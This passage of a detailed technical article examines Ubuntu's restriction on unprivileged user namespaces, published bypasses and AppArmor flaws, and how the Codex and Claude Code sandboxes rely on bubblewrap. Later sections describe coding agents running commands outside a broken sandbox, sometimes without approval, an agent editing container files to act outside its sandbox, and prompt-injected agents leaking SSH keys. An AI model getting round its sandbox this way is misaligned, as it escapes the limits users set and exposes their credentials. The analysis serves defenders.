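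But Dykstra also concedes that researchers had announced more flaws exploitable through kernel namespaces than in Apptainer and Singularity, and attributes this to the much greater scrutiny the kernel gets. The flaws still create a lot of work for supercomputing centres, because administrators have to patch urgently and interrupt running jobs. The switch also took away some of the administrators' control. A centre could once configure Apptainer to accept only certain containers, but a user who can create user namespaces can compile another copy and ignore the configuration.

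Debian names two serious bwrap bugs in four years, whereas Edera's catalogue lists 18 netfilter flaws from 2021 to 2024. The comparison is rough because the machine may need setuid-root programs besides bwrap, and people have searched the kernel harder. Even so, a small program that developers can review in full seems safer than all the kernel code that a user namespace exposes. The argument for denying user namespaces is strongest on a server where nobody runs browsers, Flatpak or rootless containers, because nothing there needs a setuid-root replacement. On a desktop, denying them weakens or disables sandboxes that people use every day against hostile web pages and files.

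A participant in Arch's 2014 discussion argued that desktop users should care about kernel flaws too, because an attacker who has taken over part of Chromium can use one to escape from its sandbox. Ubuntu tries to avoid choosing between allowing user namespaces for every program and restricting them for every program. Chrome and bwrap keep their user namespaces and don't have to be setuid root, while an unknown program gets no capabilities, but somebody has to maintain the list of permitted programs.

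### Narrower proposals

In the 2016 thread, Lutomirski listed ways to restrict user namespaces without banning them. The kernel could give a process fewer capabilities in its new namespace. It could let the process create a mount namespace but not a network namespace, though Lutomirski didn't think this would be particularly useful. It could also leave the capabilities alone but block risky facilities such as firewall administration or unusual types of network device. Lutomirski preferred using a simple list of users and groups to decide who gets permission over having a trusted program grant it.

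Upstream interest in such ideas has been limited. In May 2024 Jonathan Calmels proposed a kernel mechanism to control capabilities in user namespaces, citing distributions' own restrictions as a reason. Biederman answered that this sounded "about 5 years out of date", since as far as Biederman knew distributions had long since dropped their patches and stopped disabling the feature. Johansen (2024) replied that almost all of them still carried the extra switch but left it off by default, and that Ubuntu had just begun to limit user namespaces to known programs. Biederman was mostly right about the defaults but wrong about the patches in Debian and Arch. Johansen's "almost all" may go too far, because Red Hat uses the upstream limit.

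Apptainer's developers advise administrators to disable network namespaces where possible and leave user namespaces on, one of the options that Lutomirski doubted. According to Dykstra, almost all the kernel flaws of the preceding few years that were exploitable through user namespaces also required a network namespace. Apptainer itself rarely uses network namespaces.

Later flaws support this advice. The five flaws from 2025 and 2026 that definitely need a user namespace, and the two that probably do, are all in networking code, so denying network namespaces should have stopped all seven. It would not have stopped CVE-2022-0185, the mount-option flaw, which needed only CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

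Disabling network namespaces has almost no effect on a supercomputer that runs Apptainer. It suits other machines less well, because rootless Podman normally gives each container its own network namespace. Many sandboxes also cut a program off from the internet by putting it in an empty network namespace, so disabling these namespaces removes a useful protection along with the risk.

Solar Designer (2024), the founder of Openwall, suggested a way to keep that protection. Ubuntu had already allowed programs to create a namespace while denying them the capabilities in it. Solar Designer wanted to do the same on any distribution with one numeric setting, the greatest nesting depth at which capabilities, or perhaps only CAP_NET_ADMIN, would still work. A program that only gives up its network access doesn't need to configure anything, so it should keep working at any depth.

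With the setting at 1, Alice's rootless container could still configure its own network, because its user namespace is directly below the host's, at depth 1. If an attacker took over the database in that container and created another user namespace, the new namespace would be at depth 2 and its capabilities wouldn't work, so the attacker couldn't use it to reach nf_tables. But a malicious program that Alice runs directly on the host could create a namespace at depth 1 and get working capabilities. Solar Designer accepted this because people who run containers with their own networks probably worry more about attacks from inside the containers than from users on the host.

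Solar Designer asked whether upstream would accept such a setting and considered trying it in the meantime in LKRG, an add-on module that protects the kernel. One difficulty was applying the limit only to namespaces created by ordinary users, since the kernel doesn't appear to record whether a namespace's creator had privileges at the time.

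## Do the restrictions stop attacks?

Ubuntu's restriction stops some attacks, but how well it works depends on the release. In July 2026 a public exploit for a kernel flaw failed on a standard installation of Ubuntu 26.04. It worked on 24.04 because it included a way around the restriction that had been public for 16 months. AppArmor, which enforces the restriction, also had flaws that could let an ordinary user lift the restriction or become root directly.

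### The bypasses of 2025

On 27 March 2025 the security company Qualys published three ways around the restriction. Qualys' *Three bypasses of Ubuntu's unprivileged user namespace restrictions* recounts that its researchers discovered the restriction by accident, when an experiment with namespaces for another project failed on Ubuntu 24.04. Each bypass starts from an ordinary account and produces a user namespace with full capabilities:

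- The attacker's program switches to the AppArmor profile of an approved application, such as Chrome. Ubuntu includes a tool that does this.
- The attacker starts BusyBox, an approved shell present on both Ubuntu Server and Ubuntu Desktop, and creates the namespace from there.
- The attacker loads their own code into an approved program, such as Nautilus, the file manager on Ubuntu Desktop.

The attacker still needs a kernel flaw to gain any power over the host.

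Other people found similar bypasses at about the same time. A researcher called roddux wrote on Twitter in February 2025 that the restriction was easy to get around, and published the BusyBox bypass six days before Qualys did. In *The Journey of Bypassing Ubuntu's Unprivileged Namespace Restriction*, Pumpkin (2025) describes reading the Twitter post, studying Ubuntu's kernel code and finding a bypass within a few hours. The code restricted a program only if it was running under AppArmor's default profile, so a program could avoid the restriction by switching to a profile that imposed no limits.

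Pumpkin had hoped to use the bypass at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, but the organisers replaced Ubuntu with Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which doesn't restrict user namespaces.

All these bypasses work because Ubuntu gives permission to a program, and any approved program that can run code of the user's choosing passes its permission on to that code. BusyBox does this by design, because it includes a shell and shells are meant to run other programs. Nautilus does it because Linux lets users load extra code into the programs they start, unless those programs are setuid-root, which Nautilus isn't. Switching profiles is even easier, since the attacker gets the permission without running the approved program.

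### What Ubuntu has tightened since

Ubuntu replied that these were limits of a hardening measure, not vulnerabilities, because a bypass gives an attacker only the access that most distributions give every user. It added that "an imperfect protection remains better than no protection at all". The restriction still works, for example, when an attacker takes over an application whose AppArmor profile prevents it from starting a shell.

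That is a fair answer about severity, but Ubuntu already knew how to block profile switching. When it announced the restriction in 2023, it told users to turn on two settings, one for the restriction itself and one that stops unconfined programs from switching profiles. Ubuntu 24.04 turned on only the first by default.

In its reply, Ubuntu recommended turning on the second setting, removing the BusyBox and Nautilus profiles, and adding the restrictive bwrap profile so that Nautilus could still make thumbnails. It promised to make these protections the default in future releases and to add some of them to existing releases.

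Ubuntu 25.04 removed both profiles and added the bwrap profile, according to its release notes. Pumpkin reports that the second setting has also been on by default since that release. Johansen wanted to keep that protection when the developers disabled the namespace restriction on live images.

The changes to Ubuntu 24.04 have been less complete. An April update removed the BusyBox and Nautilus profiles (Rosbrook, 2026, *apparmor 4.0.1really4.0.1-0ubuntu0.24.04.6 (Accepted)*). In June, Klode (2026) announced another update that restored the Nautilus profile and cleared Nautilus's record of failed thumbnails, which suggests that removing the profile had broken thumbnails.

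| Way around the restriction | Ubuntu 24.04 with updates, default settings | Ubuntu 25.04 and later, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to an approved profile | Open as of July 2026 | Blocked |
| Starting BusyBox | Blocked since April 2026 | Blocked |
| Loading code into Nautilus | Open again since June 2026 | Blocked |
| Loading code into another approved program | Open if the user can run one | Probably open if the user can run one |

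The last row matters mostly on desktops. Ubuntu warned that any installed application with an unconfined profile and permission to create user namespaces could be used to bypass the restrictions. Nautilus and BusyBox were the only standard desktop programs of this kind, but people often install others, such as Chrome.

Some container managers also turn off the default setting that blocks profile switching. After upgrading a server to 26.04, a user in the forum thread *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04* found that package updates hung inside Incus containers. Programs there couldn't stop their own child processes, which eventually used up the server's memory. Turning off the setting fixed this, and the Zabbly packages of Incus now do so automatically. LXD, which Canonical develops, does the same when it starts. An administrator who installs either one may therefore reopen the easiest bypass without knowing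 it.

### CrackArmor

In March 2026 Qualys published a way for an ordinary user to approve any program. Qualys' *CrackArmor* (2026) describes nine vulnerabilities in AppArmor's kernel code. Abbasi's *CrackArmor* post on the company's blog dates the problem to Linux 4.11, released in 2017.

Administrators load and remove AppArmor profiles by writing to special files. The kernel let any user open these files and checked for permission only when someone wrote to them. An attacker could therefore open one and trick a program running as root into writing to it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem. Qualys found that su, the standard program for switching to another user's account, could be tricked this way.

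The attacker could then load, replace or remove any profile. They could strip the protection from a network service or lock everyone out of remote login. They could also let a program of their choice use user namespaces. Qualys did this on Ubuntu 24.04 with profile switching blocked, and says it would have worked even if Ubuntu had closed every publicly known bypass.

Qualys also found ways to become root, and an attacker who can do that doesn't need a user namespace. One combined AppArmor with a flaw in sudo and the mail server Postfix, which Ubuntu no longer installs by default. Others, demonstrated on Ubuntu 24.04 and Debian 13, used memory errors in the kernel code that handles AppArmor profiles.

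Abbasi estimates that the flaws affected more than 12.6 million systems. This is Qualys's count of business Linux systems with AppArmor enabled by default, so it doesn't measure how many of them an attacker could have exploited.

Ubuntu's *CrackArmor* (2026) describes a narrower risk, because the attacker must already have local access and, on a machine without containers, must also find a privileged program to trick. The method using su works only for someone who knows an account's password. An attacker who breaks into a web server usually controls a service account that has no password, so they would have to steal another account's password to use this method.

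The accounts also differ about containers. Abbasi writes that the flaws "break container isolation", but the example is the bypass of Ubuntu's namespace restriction, which doesn't get anyone out of a container. Ubuntu calls container escape theoretical and says nobody had demonstrated it, but warns that a malicious container image could exploit the flaws without tricking a privileged program.

Two weeks later, Johansen explained that this requires a privileged process to have given the container its own set of AppArmor profiles to manage, as LXD and Incus can. Alice's rootless container doesn't have its own set. For containers that do, an administrator can turn off a setting that lets container root load profiles. Johansen added that the kernel change that let LXD set up containers this way had also introduced the privilege escalation for ordinary users.

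Ubuntu uses AppArmor to keep users away from risky kernel code, but AppArmor is itself kernel code. A memory error there can give an attacker the same control over the machine as one in nf_tables. Qualys acknowledges this by citing security researcher Jann Horn's essay "Mitigations are attack surface, too". Ubuntu's own additions to AppArmor have had at least one such bug. Tenable's *CVE-2026-47331* (2026) describes a missing lock in the AppArmor code of Ubuntu's 6.8 kernel, which could let an ordinary user make the kernel use freed memory and, in theory, run the attacker's code.

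CrackArmor is not a good reason to turn off the namespace restriction. The flaws were in AppArmor years before Ubuntu introduced the restriction, and they also affected Debian, which lets ordinary users create namespaces freely. Turning off the restriction would have left the faulty code in place and made nf_tables reachable as well.

On a server that needs no user namespaces, setting the upstream kernel's limit on them to 0 is simpler and harder to get around than Ubuntu's list of approved programs. The limit doesn't depend on AppArmor, so loading a new AppArmor profile can't lift it.

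### One exploit on many distributions

The best evidence for the restriction comes from tests of OVSwrap, a flaw in the kernel component of Open vSwitch, a virtual network switch. Manizada (2026) published the flaw on 28 July 2026 in *OVSwrap (CVE-2026-64531)*, along with an exploit and results from many distributions.

Open vSwitch stored the length of certain instructions in a field with a maximum value of 65,535. If an instruction was longer, the number wrapped around to a small value, and the kernel later read part of the attacker's data as new instructions. The faulty code was 13 years old, but a limit on the total size of the instructions had kept it harmless. Developers removed that limit in March 2025 because it caused failures in large cloud systems.

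The exploit needs a kernel with Open vSwitch and connection-tracking support. The attacker also needs CAP_NET_ADMIN over a network namespace they control, which they can get through a user namespace. The machine doesn't have to be using a virtual switch, because the kernel can load the Open vSwitch module on request. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the exploit came with data for about 800 kernel builds, so an attacker could use it on many machines with little work.

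| Systems tested | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlmaLinux 9 and 10; Alpine 3.22 to 3.24; Amazon Linux 2023; Arch, standard kernels; CentOS Stream 9 and 10; Debian 12 and 13; Fedora 42 to 44; Gentoo; Kali 2026.1; Linux Mint 22.3; NixOS 24.11 to 26.05; openSUSE Tumbleweed; Pop!_OS 22.04 and 24.04; Rocky Linux 9 and 10; Ubuntu 22.04 | Exploitable by default | Affected kernel, and ordinary users could get the capability |
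| Fedora 40 and 41 | Exploitable after an ordinary update | The original kernel was unaffected |
| Ubuntu 24.04 Desktop and Server | Exploitable by default | The policy blocked the direct route, but the exploit switched profiles |
| Ubuntu 26.04 Desktop, Server and cloud kernels | Blocked by default | Exploitable once the tester turned off the AppArmor restriction |
| Arch, hardened kernel | Blocked by default | Exploitable once the tester allowed unprivileged user namespaces |
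| Oracle Linux 8, 9 and 10 | Not exploitable by default | Exploitable after installing and loading missing kernel modules |
| Linux Mint 21.3 | Not exploitable by default | Exploitable after installing an optional newer kernel |
| Amazon Linux 2; Debian 11; openSUSE Leap 16.0; Rocky Linux 8; Ubuntu 18.04 and 20.04 | Not exploitable | Kernels kept the old size limit |

Turning off one setting made Ubuntu 26.04 exploitable, so the kernel was vulnerable and the policy had been stopping the attack. The same happened with Arch's hardened kernel, which uses a simpler switch.

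Manizada's post lists Ubuntu 24.04 among the systems exploitable by default but doesn't explain how the exploit gets past AppArmor there. The Hacker News reports that AppArmor blocked the exploit's first attempt, but the exploit then switched to an approved profile. Ubuntu 24.04 was therefore exploitable through the bypass that its developers had known how to close since 2023.

In this test of one exploit, run by the person who wrote it, 26.04 stopped both the direct attack and a well-known bypass. The test can't show how long the policy would hold against someone looking for a new bypass. Manizada also thought the flaw might allow an escape from a container that already has CAP_NET_ADMIN, but had not tested this. The policy wouldn't prevent such an escape.

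The policy protected at least some Ubuntu users while they waited for a fix. Ubuntu's *USN-8659-1* (2026) announced kernel updates for an Open vSwitch flaw on 20 August, 23 days after Manizada's exploit became public. The notice gives few details, but the flaw is very likely OVSwrap. Until the updates arrived, administrators of 24.04 machines had to block the module themselves or find another workaround, while a standard 26.04 machine already stopped the published exploit.

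Pedit COW, the traffic control flaw from June 2026, is a second case. Ubuntu's *pedit COW kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) says that AppArmor blocks the attack on 26.04, but it lists every release from 18.04 to 25.10 as affected. Splunk's *Linux Apparmor Bypass Via Aaexec* reports that an exploit for this flaw also switched profiles, which explains why 24.04 is affected.

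The entry for 25.10 is puzzling because that release also blocks profile switching by default. Perhaps 26.04 closed some other route, or Ubuntu was being cautious about the older release. It is also unclear whether the ZDI-CAN-33367 exploit, which worked on 26.04, got around the restriction.

### Ready-made exploits and attackers who adapt

Even a restriction with known bypasses stops an exploit that simply creates a user namespace and relies on having capabilities in it. Most distributions allow this, so an exploit developed on one of them may well fail on Ubuntu.

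That advantage doesn't last long once a bypass is public. The exploits for OVSwrap and pedit COW both included profile switching, so someone who downloaded either one didn't need to know about AppArmor. Administrators of 24.04 machines with default settings should assume that a public exploit for a namespace-dependent flaw will work there. On 26.04 an attacker would need a new bypass, or an approved program that accepts the attacker's code. A plain server has fewer such programs than a developer's desktop.

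A capable attacker can also choose a flaw that doesn't require a namespace, such as the RxRPC half of Dirty Frag. Ubuntu had to patch the kernel against Dirty Frag in every release from 18.04 to 26.04, including the release whose policy later stopped OVSwrap.

The restriction can help administrators notice an attack even when it fails to prevent one. Splunk has published a detection rule for programs that start under the Chrome, Flatpak or Trinity profile but don't appear to be the application the profile is meant for. On a distribution without the restriction, an attacker has no reason to switch profiles, and creating a user namespace looks much like normal browser activity.

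On Ubuntu 24.04, administrators can themselves turn on the setting that blocks profile switching. This would have stopped the fallback in the OVSwrap exploit, and it causes little disruption on a machine that doesn't run LXD or Incus. They would still need the April 2026 update that removed the BusyBox profile, since otherwise an attacker could use BusyBox instead.

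## How do coding agents' sandboxes depend on user namespaces?

On Linux, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code both use bubblewrap to sandbox the commands they run, and bubblewrap normally needs an unprivileged user namespace. On a machine that doesn't allow one, the sandbox can't start. The user then has to make an exception for bubblewrap, relax the machine's policy or let the agent work without a sandbox. In some setups, the agent continues unsandboxed without asking.

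### What the sandbox has to do

If Alice starts a coding agent on her laptop, its commands run under her account, so file permissions don't stop them from reading her SSH keys or changing the files her shell runs when she logs in. A command can do harm because the model made a mistake, a package the agent installed contains malicious code, or the agent followed instructions hidden in a web page.

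The agent could ask Alice to approve every command, but Anthropic's *Sandboxing* points out that people who have to approve many requests may pay less attention to each one. A sandbox lets the agent run routine commands without asking, because the operating system limits which files those commands can read, which they can change and what they can reach on the network.

The file limits and the network limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys. It could also tamper with other software on the machine to get network access if its file access weren't limited.

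The sandbox also has to cover every program that a command starts, directly or indirectly. Running a project's tests can start compilers, package managers and scripts, and what they will do can't be predicted from the command alone. OpenAI designed Codex to keep all these programs in the same sandbox as the command.

bubblewrap can do all this with namespaces. In a new mount namespace, it can make the file tree read-only, make the project folder writable and hide chosen files. In a new network namespace with no outside connection, a command can't reach the internet. According to Debian's notes, bubblewrap can get the capabilities for this from a new user namespace, so it doesn't need root where ordinary users can create one.

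### Why Codex switched to bubblewrap

In November 2025, Codex still controlled file access with Landlock and blocked the network with a seccomp filter, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). Landlock is a Linux security module that lets a process restrict its own file access before it starts another program, which inherits the restriction. Neither mechanism needs a namespace.

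Before the switch, Codex also used a user namespace to add some read-only mounts to this sandbox. On machines that denied the namespace, the whole setup failed. OpenAI changed Codex to skip the mounts on those machines and continue with Landlock alone, so users got a weaker sandbox but could keep working.

OpenAI added bubblewrap as an option in early February 2026 but left it off by default so that its developers could test it first, according to the project's change history. OpenAI made it the default on 11 March (OpenAI, *codex-linux-sandbox*, 2026), and the change reached users in version 0.115.0.

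OpenAI explains why it prefers bubblewrap most clearly in its notes on a later bug, where it says that going back to Landlock would weaken the default sandbox and break "proxy-routed and split-policy cases".

A proxy-routed command can use the network only through a program that checks where each connection goes. A sandbox can enforce this by running the command in a network namespace where the proxy is the only way to reach the network. A seccomp filter can't enforce it. The filter can detect an attempt to connect, but can't read the destination address, which is in the command's memory, so it can block all connections but can't allow only those to the proxy.

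"Split-policy" seems to mean rules that treat part of a folder differently from the rest, such as a writable project whose Git settings are read-only. Landlock rules grant access to a folder and everything below it, so an exception inside the folder is hard to express. bubblewrap can put a read-only mount on top of that part.

### The failure in version 0.115.0

OpenAI shipped its own copy of bwrap with Codex. After the release of 0.115.0, Codex's default sandbox began to fail on Ubuntu machines. An investigation cited in OpenAI's notes on the fix found that Ubuntu's own /usr/bin/bwrap worked on the affected machines, but a copy of bwrap elsewhere did not.

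The reason was that Ubuntu's AppArmor profile for bwrap applies only to /usr/bin/bwrap, so AppArmor treated the copy inside Codex as an unknown program. Portable applications that include bubblewrap had already had this problem.

Users saw one of two errors. In the first, bwrap could not write the user ID map. The second, "loopback: Failed RTM_NEWADDR: Operation not permitted", meant that bwrap had a new network namespace but could not give an address to the loopback device, which programs on the same machine use to talk to each other. Setting that address requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, which Ubuntu denies to unapproved programs. Neither message mentions AppArmor, so users were unlikely to work out the cause from the error alone.

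In version 0.116.0, OpenAI fixed the problem by making Codex prefer the system's bwrap when there is one. Codex searches the directories in `PATH` but ignores any copy in the current working directory, presumably to stop a malicious project from supplying a fake bwrap. If Codex finds no bwrap, it uses the bundled one, which it still included as of version 0.170.0 in November 2026, judging by Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

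Using the system's copy of bwrap caused another failure on distributions that ship a version older than 0.9.0, because those versions lack an option that Codex relied on. OpenAI first made Codex fall back to its bundled copy on those systems, and later made Codex work without the option.

Since April 2026, Codex has also tested bwrap at startup by trying to create a user namespace and a network namespace. Codex warns the user if the test produces any of four known errors, including the two from Ubuntu (OpenAI, 2026). Previously, the user learned of the problem only when a command failed.

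Codex no longer falls back to Landlock automatically, so the user has to turn it on with a setting that has "legacy" in its name. An administrator who denies user namespaces on purpose could reasonably choose Landlock, since limited file rules and a blocked network are much better than no sandbox.

### Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a sandbox for shell commands that is off by default. Users can turn it on with a command or in their settings. It is built on sandbox-runtime, an open-source package from Anthropic that uses bubblewrap on Linux.

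By default, a command in the sandbox can change files only in the working directory, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Even there, it can't change certain files, such as shell startup files, Git hooks and Claude Code's own settings. A command that could edit those might gain more access the next time another program used them.

Reading is much less restricted, and a sandboxed command can read almost the whole machine, including files that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credential files to block, so Alice has to name her SSH folder herself if she wants to stop commands from reading it. The default sandbox therefore relies on its network limits to keep her keys from leaving the machine.

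Claude Code puts each command in a separate network namespace with no connection to the outside. A relay program, socat, carries traffic to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested hostname against a list of allowed hosts, which starts empty. In the ordinary interactive mode, the user has to approve each new host. Tools that ignore proxy settings, including most database drivers, can't connect.

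The proxy doesn't normally decrypt traffic, so it relies on the host name that the program gives it. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might use this to reach a host that isn't allowed. Allowing a broad site such as GitHub also gives malicious code a place to upload data.

On Linux the sandbox requires bubblewrap and socat. An optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs use to talk to services on the same machine. One such socket controls Docker. If Alice is allowed to use Docker and hasn't installed the filter, a sandboxed command can probably use that socket to get root on the host, even though the command's network namespace is empty.

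The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) and local MCP servers (which give the agent extra tools) run with the user's full access. A user can sandbox all of these together by running Claude Code itself inside sandbox-runtime, a use Anthropic describes as a beta research preview.

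### Getting past Ubuntu's restriction

Both companies tell Ubuntu users how to make bubblewrap work, but their advice differs in how much protection it removes.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that Ubuntu 25.04 should need no extra setup once bubblewrap is installed, because that release includes the restrictive bwrap profile. On Ubuntu 24.04, it advises users to install and load that profile themselves. If this doesn't help, it says they can turn off the AppArmor restriction on user namespaces for the whole machine.

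Another version of the same page, apparently older, doesn't mention the profile. In that version, OpenAI's only remedy for distributions with the restriction is to switch it off. The wording could also mislead people, because OpenAI describes a command that disables the setting as a way to "enable" it.

Switching off the restriction affects every program Alice runs, not only Codex, and it was enough to make Ubuntu 26.04 vulnerable to the OVSwrap exploit. The command in OpenAI's instructions switches it off only until the next restart, but that may encourage users to make the change permanent.

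Anthropic tells users to add an AppArmor profile for /usr/bin/bwrap and doesn't suggest switching off the restriction. The profile in *Sandboxing* is the "unconfined" type that Ubuntu gives to Chrome but refused to give bwrap.

Anthropic says that its profile applies only to bwrap and not to the commands bwrap runs. That doesn't address Ubuntu's objection that an exploit could start itself through bwrap. OpenAI recommends a restrictive profile, which prevents this. Anthropic's profile is still safer than turning off the restriction altogether, since an attacker has to know to go through bwrap.

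Anthropic also tells too many users to add the looser profile. Its instructions for Ubuntu "24.04 and later" are to add it whenever the restriction is on. On 25.04 and later, the restriction is on by default, but Ubuntu already has a working profile for bwrap, so those users would weaken their machines' security unnecessarily.

OpenAI turns off the restriction automatically in one place, its *Codex GitHub Action*. The action lets a project use Codex in automated GitHub Actions jobs that run on its code, for example to review a proposed change. On Linux machines that GitHub hosts, it enables unprivileged user namespaces and turns off Ubuntu's AppArmor restriction before Codex starts. According to the change that added this step, it works around the same loopback error that Codex users had seen on their own machines.

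This is less risky than on a laptop. A hosted runner is temporary and has none of Alice's personal files on it. The account that runs the job can also normally become root with sudo, so it doesn't need a privilege escalation at first.

But by default the action takes away sudo just before it starts Codex, partly to protect the OpenAI API key. The key passes through a proxy on the same runner, and a process that can read the proxy's memory can read the key. Once sudo is gone, an attacker could use a kernel flaw that needs a user namespace to become root again and take the key. OpenAI switches off the restriction to get a working sandbox, which somewhat weakens its own protection.

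The action also stops Codex and everything it starts from gaining privileges through setuid-root programs, so a setuid-root copy of bwrap wouldn't work and bwrap has to use a user namespace.

People who host their own runners have to allow user namespaces themselves. These machines are often reused across jobs, so an attacker who gains root in one job could interfere with later ones. An AppArmor exception for bwrap makes more sense on these machines than copying what the action does on GitHub's runners.

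### Agents inside containers

Many people run a coding agent in a Docker container so it can work without asking for approval. If they also want the agent's own sandbox, bubblewrap has to build it inside the container, and the container's restrictions often interfere.

Docker's default seccomp filter prevents most containers from creating a user namespace. Even in a container that allows it, other steps in setting up the sandbox can fail, as happened when Codex ran as root. bubblewrap doesn't automatically create a user namespace for a process with user ID 0, because it relies on root already having the necessary capabilities. Root in a container usually lacks CAP_SYS_ADMIN, so bubblewrap could not create the other namespaces. OpenAI fixed this by making Codex always request a user namespace explicitly.

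Another problem is mounting /proc, which shows information about running processes. A sandbox with its own PID namespace should have its own /proc, so that commands see only the processes inside the sandbox. But Docker hides parts of /proc from its containers, and the kernel doesn't let an unprivileged container mount a new copy that would expose the hidden parts.

When this happens, Codex tries again without mounting /proc. Claude Code's sandboxed commands fail until the user turns on enableWeakerNestedSandbox, a setting that gives them the container's existing /proc. Commands can then see information about processes outside their sandbox. Anthropic says the setting "considerably weakens security" and should be used only where something else provides the isolation. Codex's approach is more convenient, but Claude Code's makes users choose the weaker sandbox knowingly.

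Some fixes weaken the container instead. After Codex failed in an Ubuntu 24.04 container, the developer asepalazhari recommended making bwrap setuid root in the image and running the container without its AppArmor profile "for the most reliable setup". According to the post, this works reliably when the container already runs as root. In that case the setuid bit makes no difference, because root starts bwrap anyway. If the fix works there, it is probably because of the AppArmor change, and Docker's seccomp filter would still have to permit the namespace.

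Removing the container's AppArmor profile to make an inner sandbox work is a poor tradeoff. The agent's commands then run in a sandbox, but anything that escapes it faces a weaker container. Docker's default profile, for example, blocks most of the harmful writes in CVE-2025-31133, one of the runc escapes from November 2025. Because the container separates the agent from the host, it is usually better to give up the inner sandbox than to weaken the container.

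A user can also leave out the inner sandbox and rely on the container. Codex has a policy named "external-sandbox", under which it doesn't warn about a missing bwrap. Without the inner sandbox, every command can read whatever the container holds, including the agent's own credentials and any folders the user has shared with it, and can use all of the container's network access.

Running the agent on the host and letting it start containers creates a different weakness. Docker commands don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests excluding the ones a project needs from the sandbox. Excluded commands run with the user's full access, and Anthropic warns against a pattern that matches every Docker command. Even a narrow exclusion can be dangerous. If Alice excludes the command that starts her project's containers, Claude can edit the file that describes those containers and then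 run the command outside the sandbox.

### When a sandbox fails without anyone noticing

Coding agents differ in what they do when the sandbox can't start. The table also includes Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

| Agent and problem | What happens to commands | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, namespace denied | Sandboxed commands fail | A warning at startup |
| Claude Code, bubblewrap or socat missing | They run without a sandbox, by default | A warning, according to the May 2026 documentation |
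| Claude Code, bubblewrap installed but unable to finish its setup | They fail, and Claude may retry them without a sandbox | An error, and sometimes a request for approval |
| Cursor, sandbox check fails on Ubuntu 24.04 | The user can't choose to run them in the sandbox | No explanation |

Cursor's behaviour is the hardest to notice. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Ubuntu 24.04.4 LTS* explains that a package meant to supply the AppArmor profile covered only remote connections. On an ordinary desktop, the sandbox check therefore failed silently and the option to run a command in the sandbox didn't appear, so a user who had never seen the option wouldn't know it was missing.

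In *Linux*, another thread on that forum, a user had tried to fix the problem by making Cursor's sandbox program setuid root. The kernel then refused the ID map, which produced a different error. According to the reply, the original problem was a known issue that affected many users on Ubuntu 24.04 and later, and undoing the change would probably bring back the first error.

Claude Code's default is riskier, because the agent keeps running commands when the sandbox can't start. If Alice turns on the sandbox on her laptop and then copies her settings to a server without socat, Claude Code runs commands there with her full access. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit instead, and Anthropic recommends it for organisations that require sandboxing.

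That setting may not help when bubblewrap is installed but Ubuntu's policy stops it from working. Anthropic describes the startup check as a search for missing packages, so an installed bwrap would pass. The commands then fail one by one. In *Unblocking Claude Code Sandbox bwrap issue*, bachsofttrick (2026) disliked Claude Code's sandbox at first because it kept stopping "at random times". The loopback error was the cause, and an AppArmor profile for bwrap fixed it.

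When a sandboxed command fails, Claude can examine the error and try the command again outside the sandbox. Who approves the retry depends on how the user has configured Claude Code:

| Permission setting | Who approves an unsandboxed retry |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic approval of file edits only | The user |
| Auto mode | A separate AI model |
| "bypassPermissions" mode | Nobody |
| "dontAsk" mode | Nobody can, and Claude Code refuses it |
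| A rule that already allows the command | Nobody, in most cases |

In the last row, Alice may have allowed a command such as npm, which installs packages, because she expected it to run in the sandbox. If the sandbox is broken, the same rule lets the command run with her full access and without a prompt. A broken sandbox also makes every command fail, so a user who does get prompts will soon approve them by habit. Claude Code has a strict mode that turns off these retries.

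A coding agent's sandbox can fail for reasons other than a distribution's restriction on user namespaces. In *Linux sandbox*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity reports that the agent could not run any commands in its sandbox, even though the same kind of namespace operation worked by hand and the system's limits were not the problem. Turning off all of the machine's protections might not fix a failure like this.

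A sandbox can also start normally but fail to enforce its rules. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in sandbox-runtime before version 0.0.16. If the user's policy listed no allowed domains, the program didn't properly enforce the network limits, so commands could make requests outside the sandbox. The bug affected users with the strictest network policies, and no error would have alerted them because their commands worked.

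Users who get tired of errors can turn off the sandbox completely. In Codex, the "danger-full-access" mode removes both the file and network restrictions. OpenAI says to use it only when the user wants Codex to have full access, but when every command fails on Ubuntu, switching modes is much quicker than learning about AppArmor profiles. Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces then still protects the machine from some kernel exploits, but the agent can read and change everything in the user's account.

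The simplest precaution is to test the sandbox. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a file in the home directory, outside the folders where the sandbox permits writing. If the file appears, the command ran without the file limits. The request has to go through Claude because commands typed into Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. The user also has to refuse any offer to retry the command unsandboxed, since the retry would create the file even if the sandbox was working.

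## Can sandboxed code use the namespace against the kernel?

bubblewrap needs capabilities while it builds a sandbox, but normally gives them up before it starts the agent's command. The command can get all of them back by creating another user namespace inside the first, unless something prevents it. Docker and Flatpak prevent it by default. Codex apparently doesn't, and it is unclear whether Claude Code does.

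### The sandboxed command and everything else

If Alice's laptop lets ordinary users create user namespaces, any program running under her account can create them, including commands in the agent's sandbox unless the sandbox blocks this. The sandbox has no control over programs outside it, such as a malicious editor extension or an install script that Alice starts in her own terminal. For those, she depends on the host's policy.

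Most Linux distributions start services with systemd, which can stop a service from creating namespaces. In the 2023 Openwall thread about an nf_tables flaw, David Leadbeater ran a shell inside a user namespace with this setting on. The shell could not create another user namespace, and Leadbeater called the setting "a worthwhile hardening". But it covers one service at a time. If an administrator applies it only to the SSH server, a user could still run an exploit through the cron scheduler, so the administrator would have to check every service.

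### The order of setup

A well-built sandbox goes through five steps:

1. bwrap creates a user namespace, in which it has every capability, and the other namespaces the sandbox needs.
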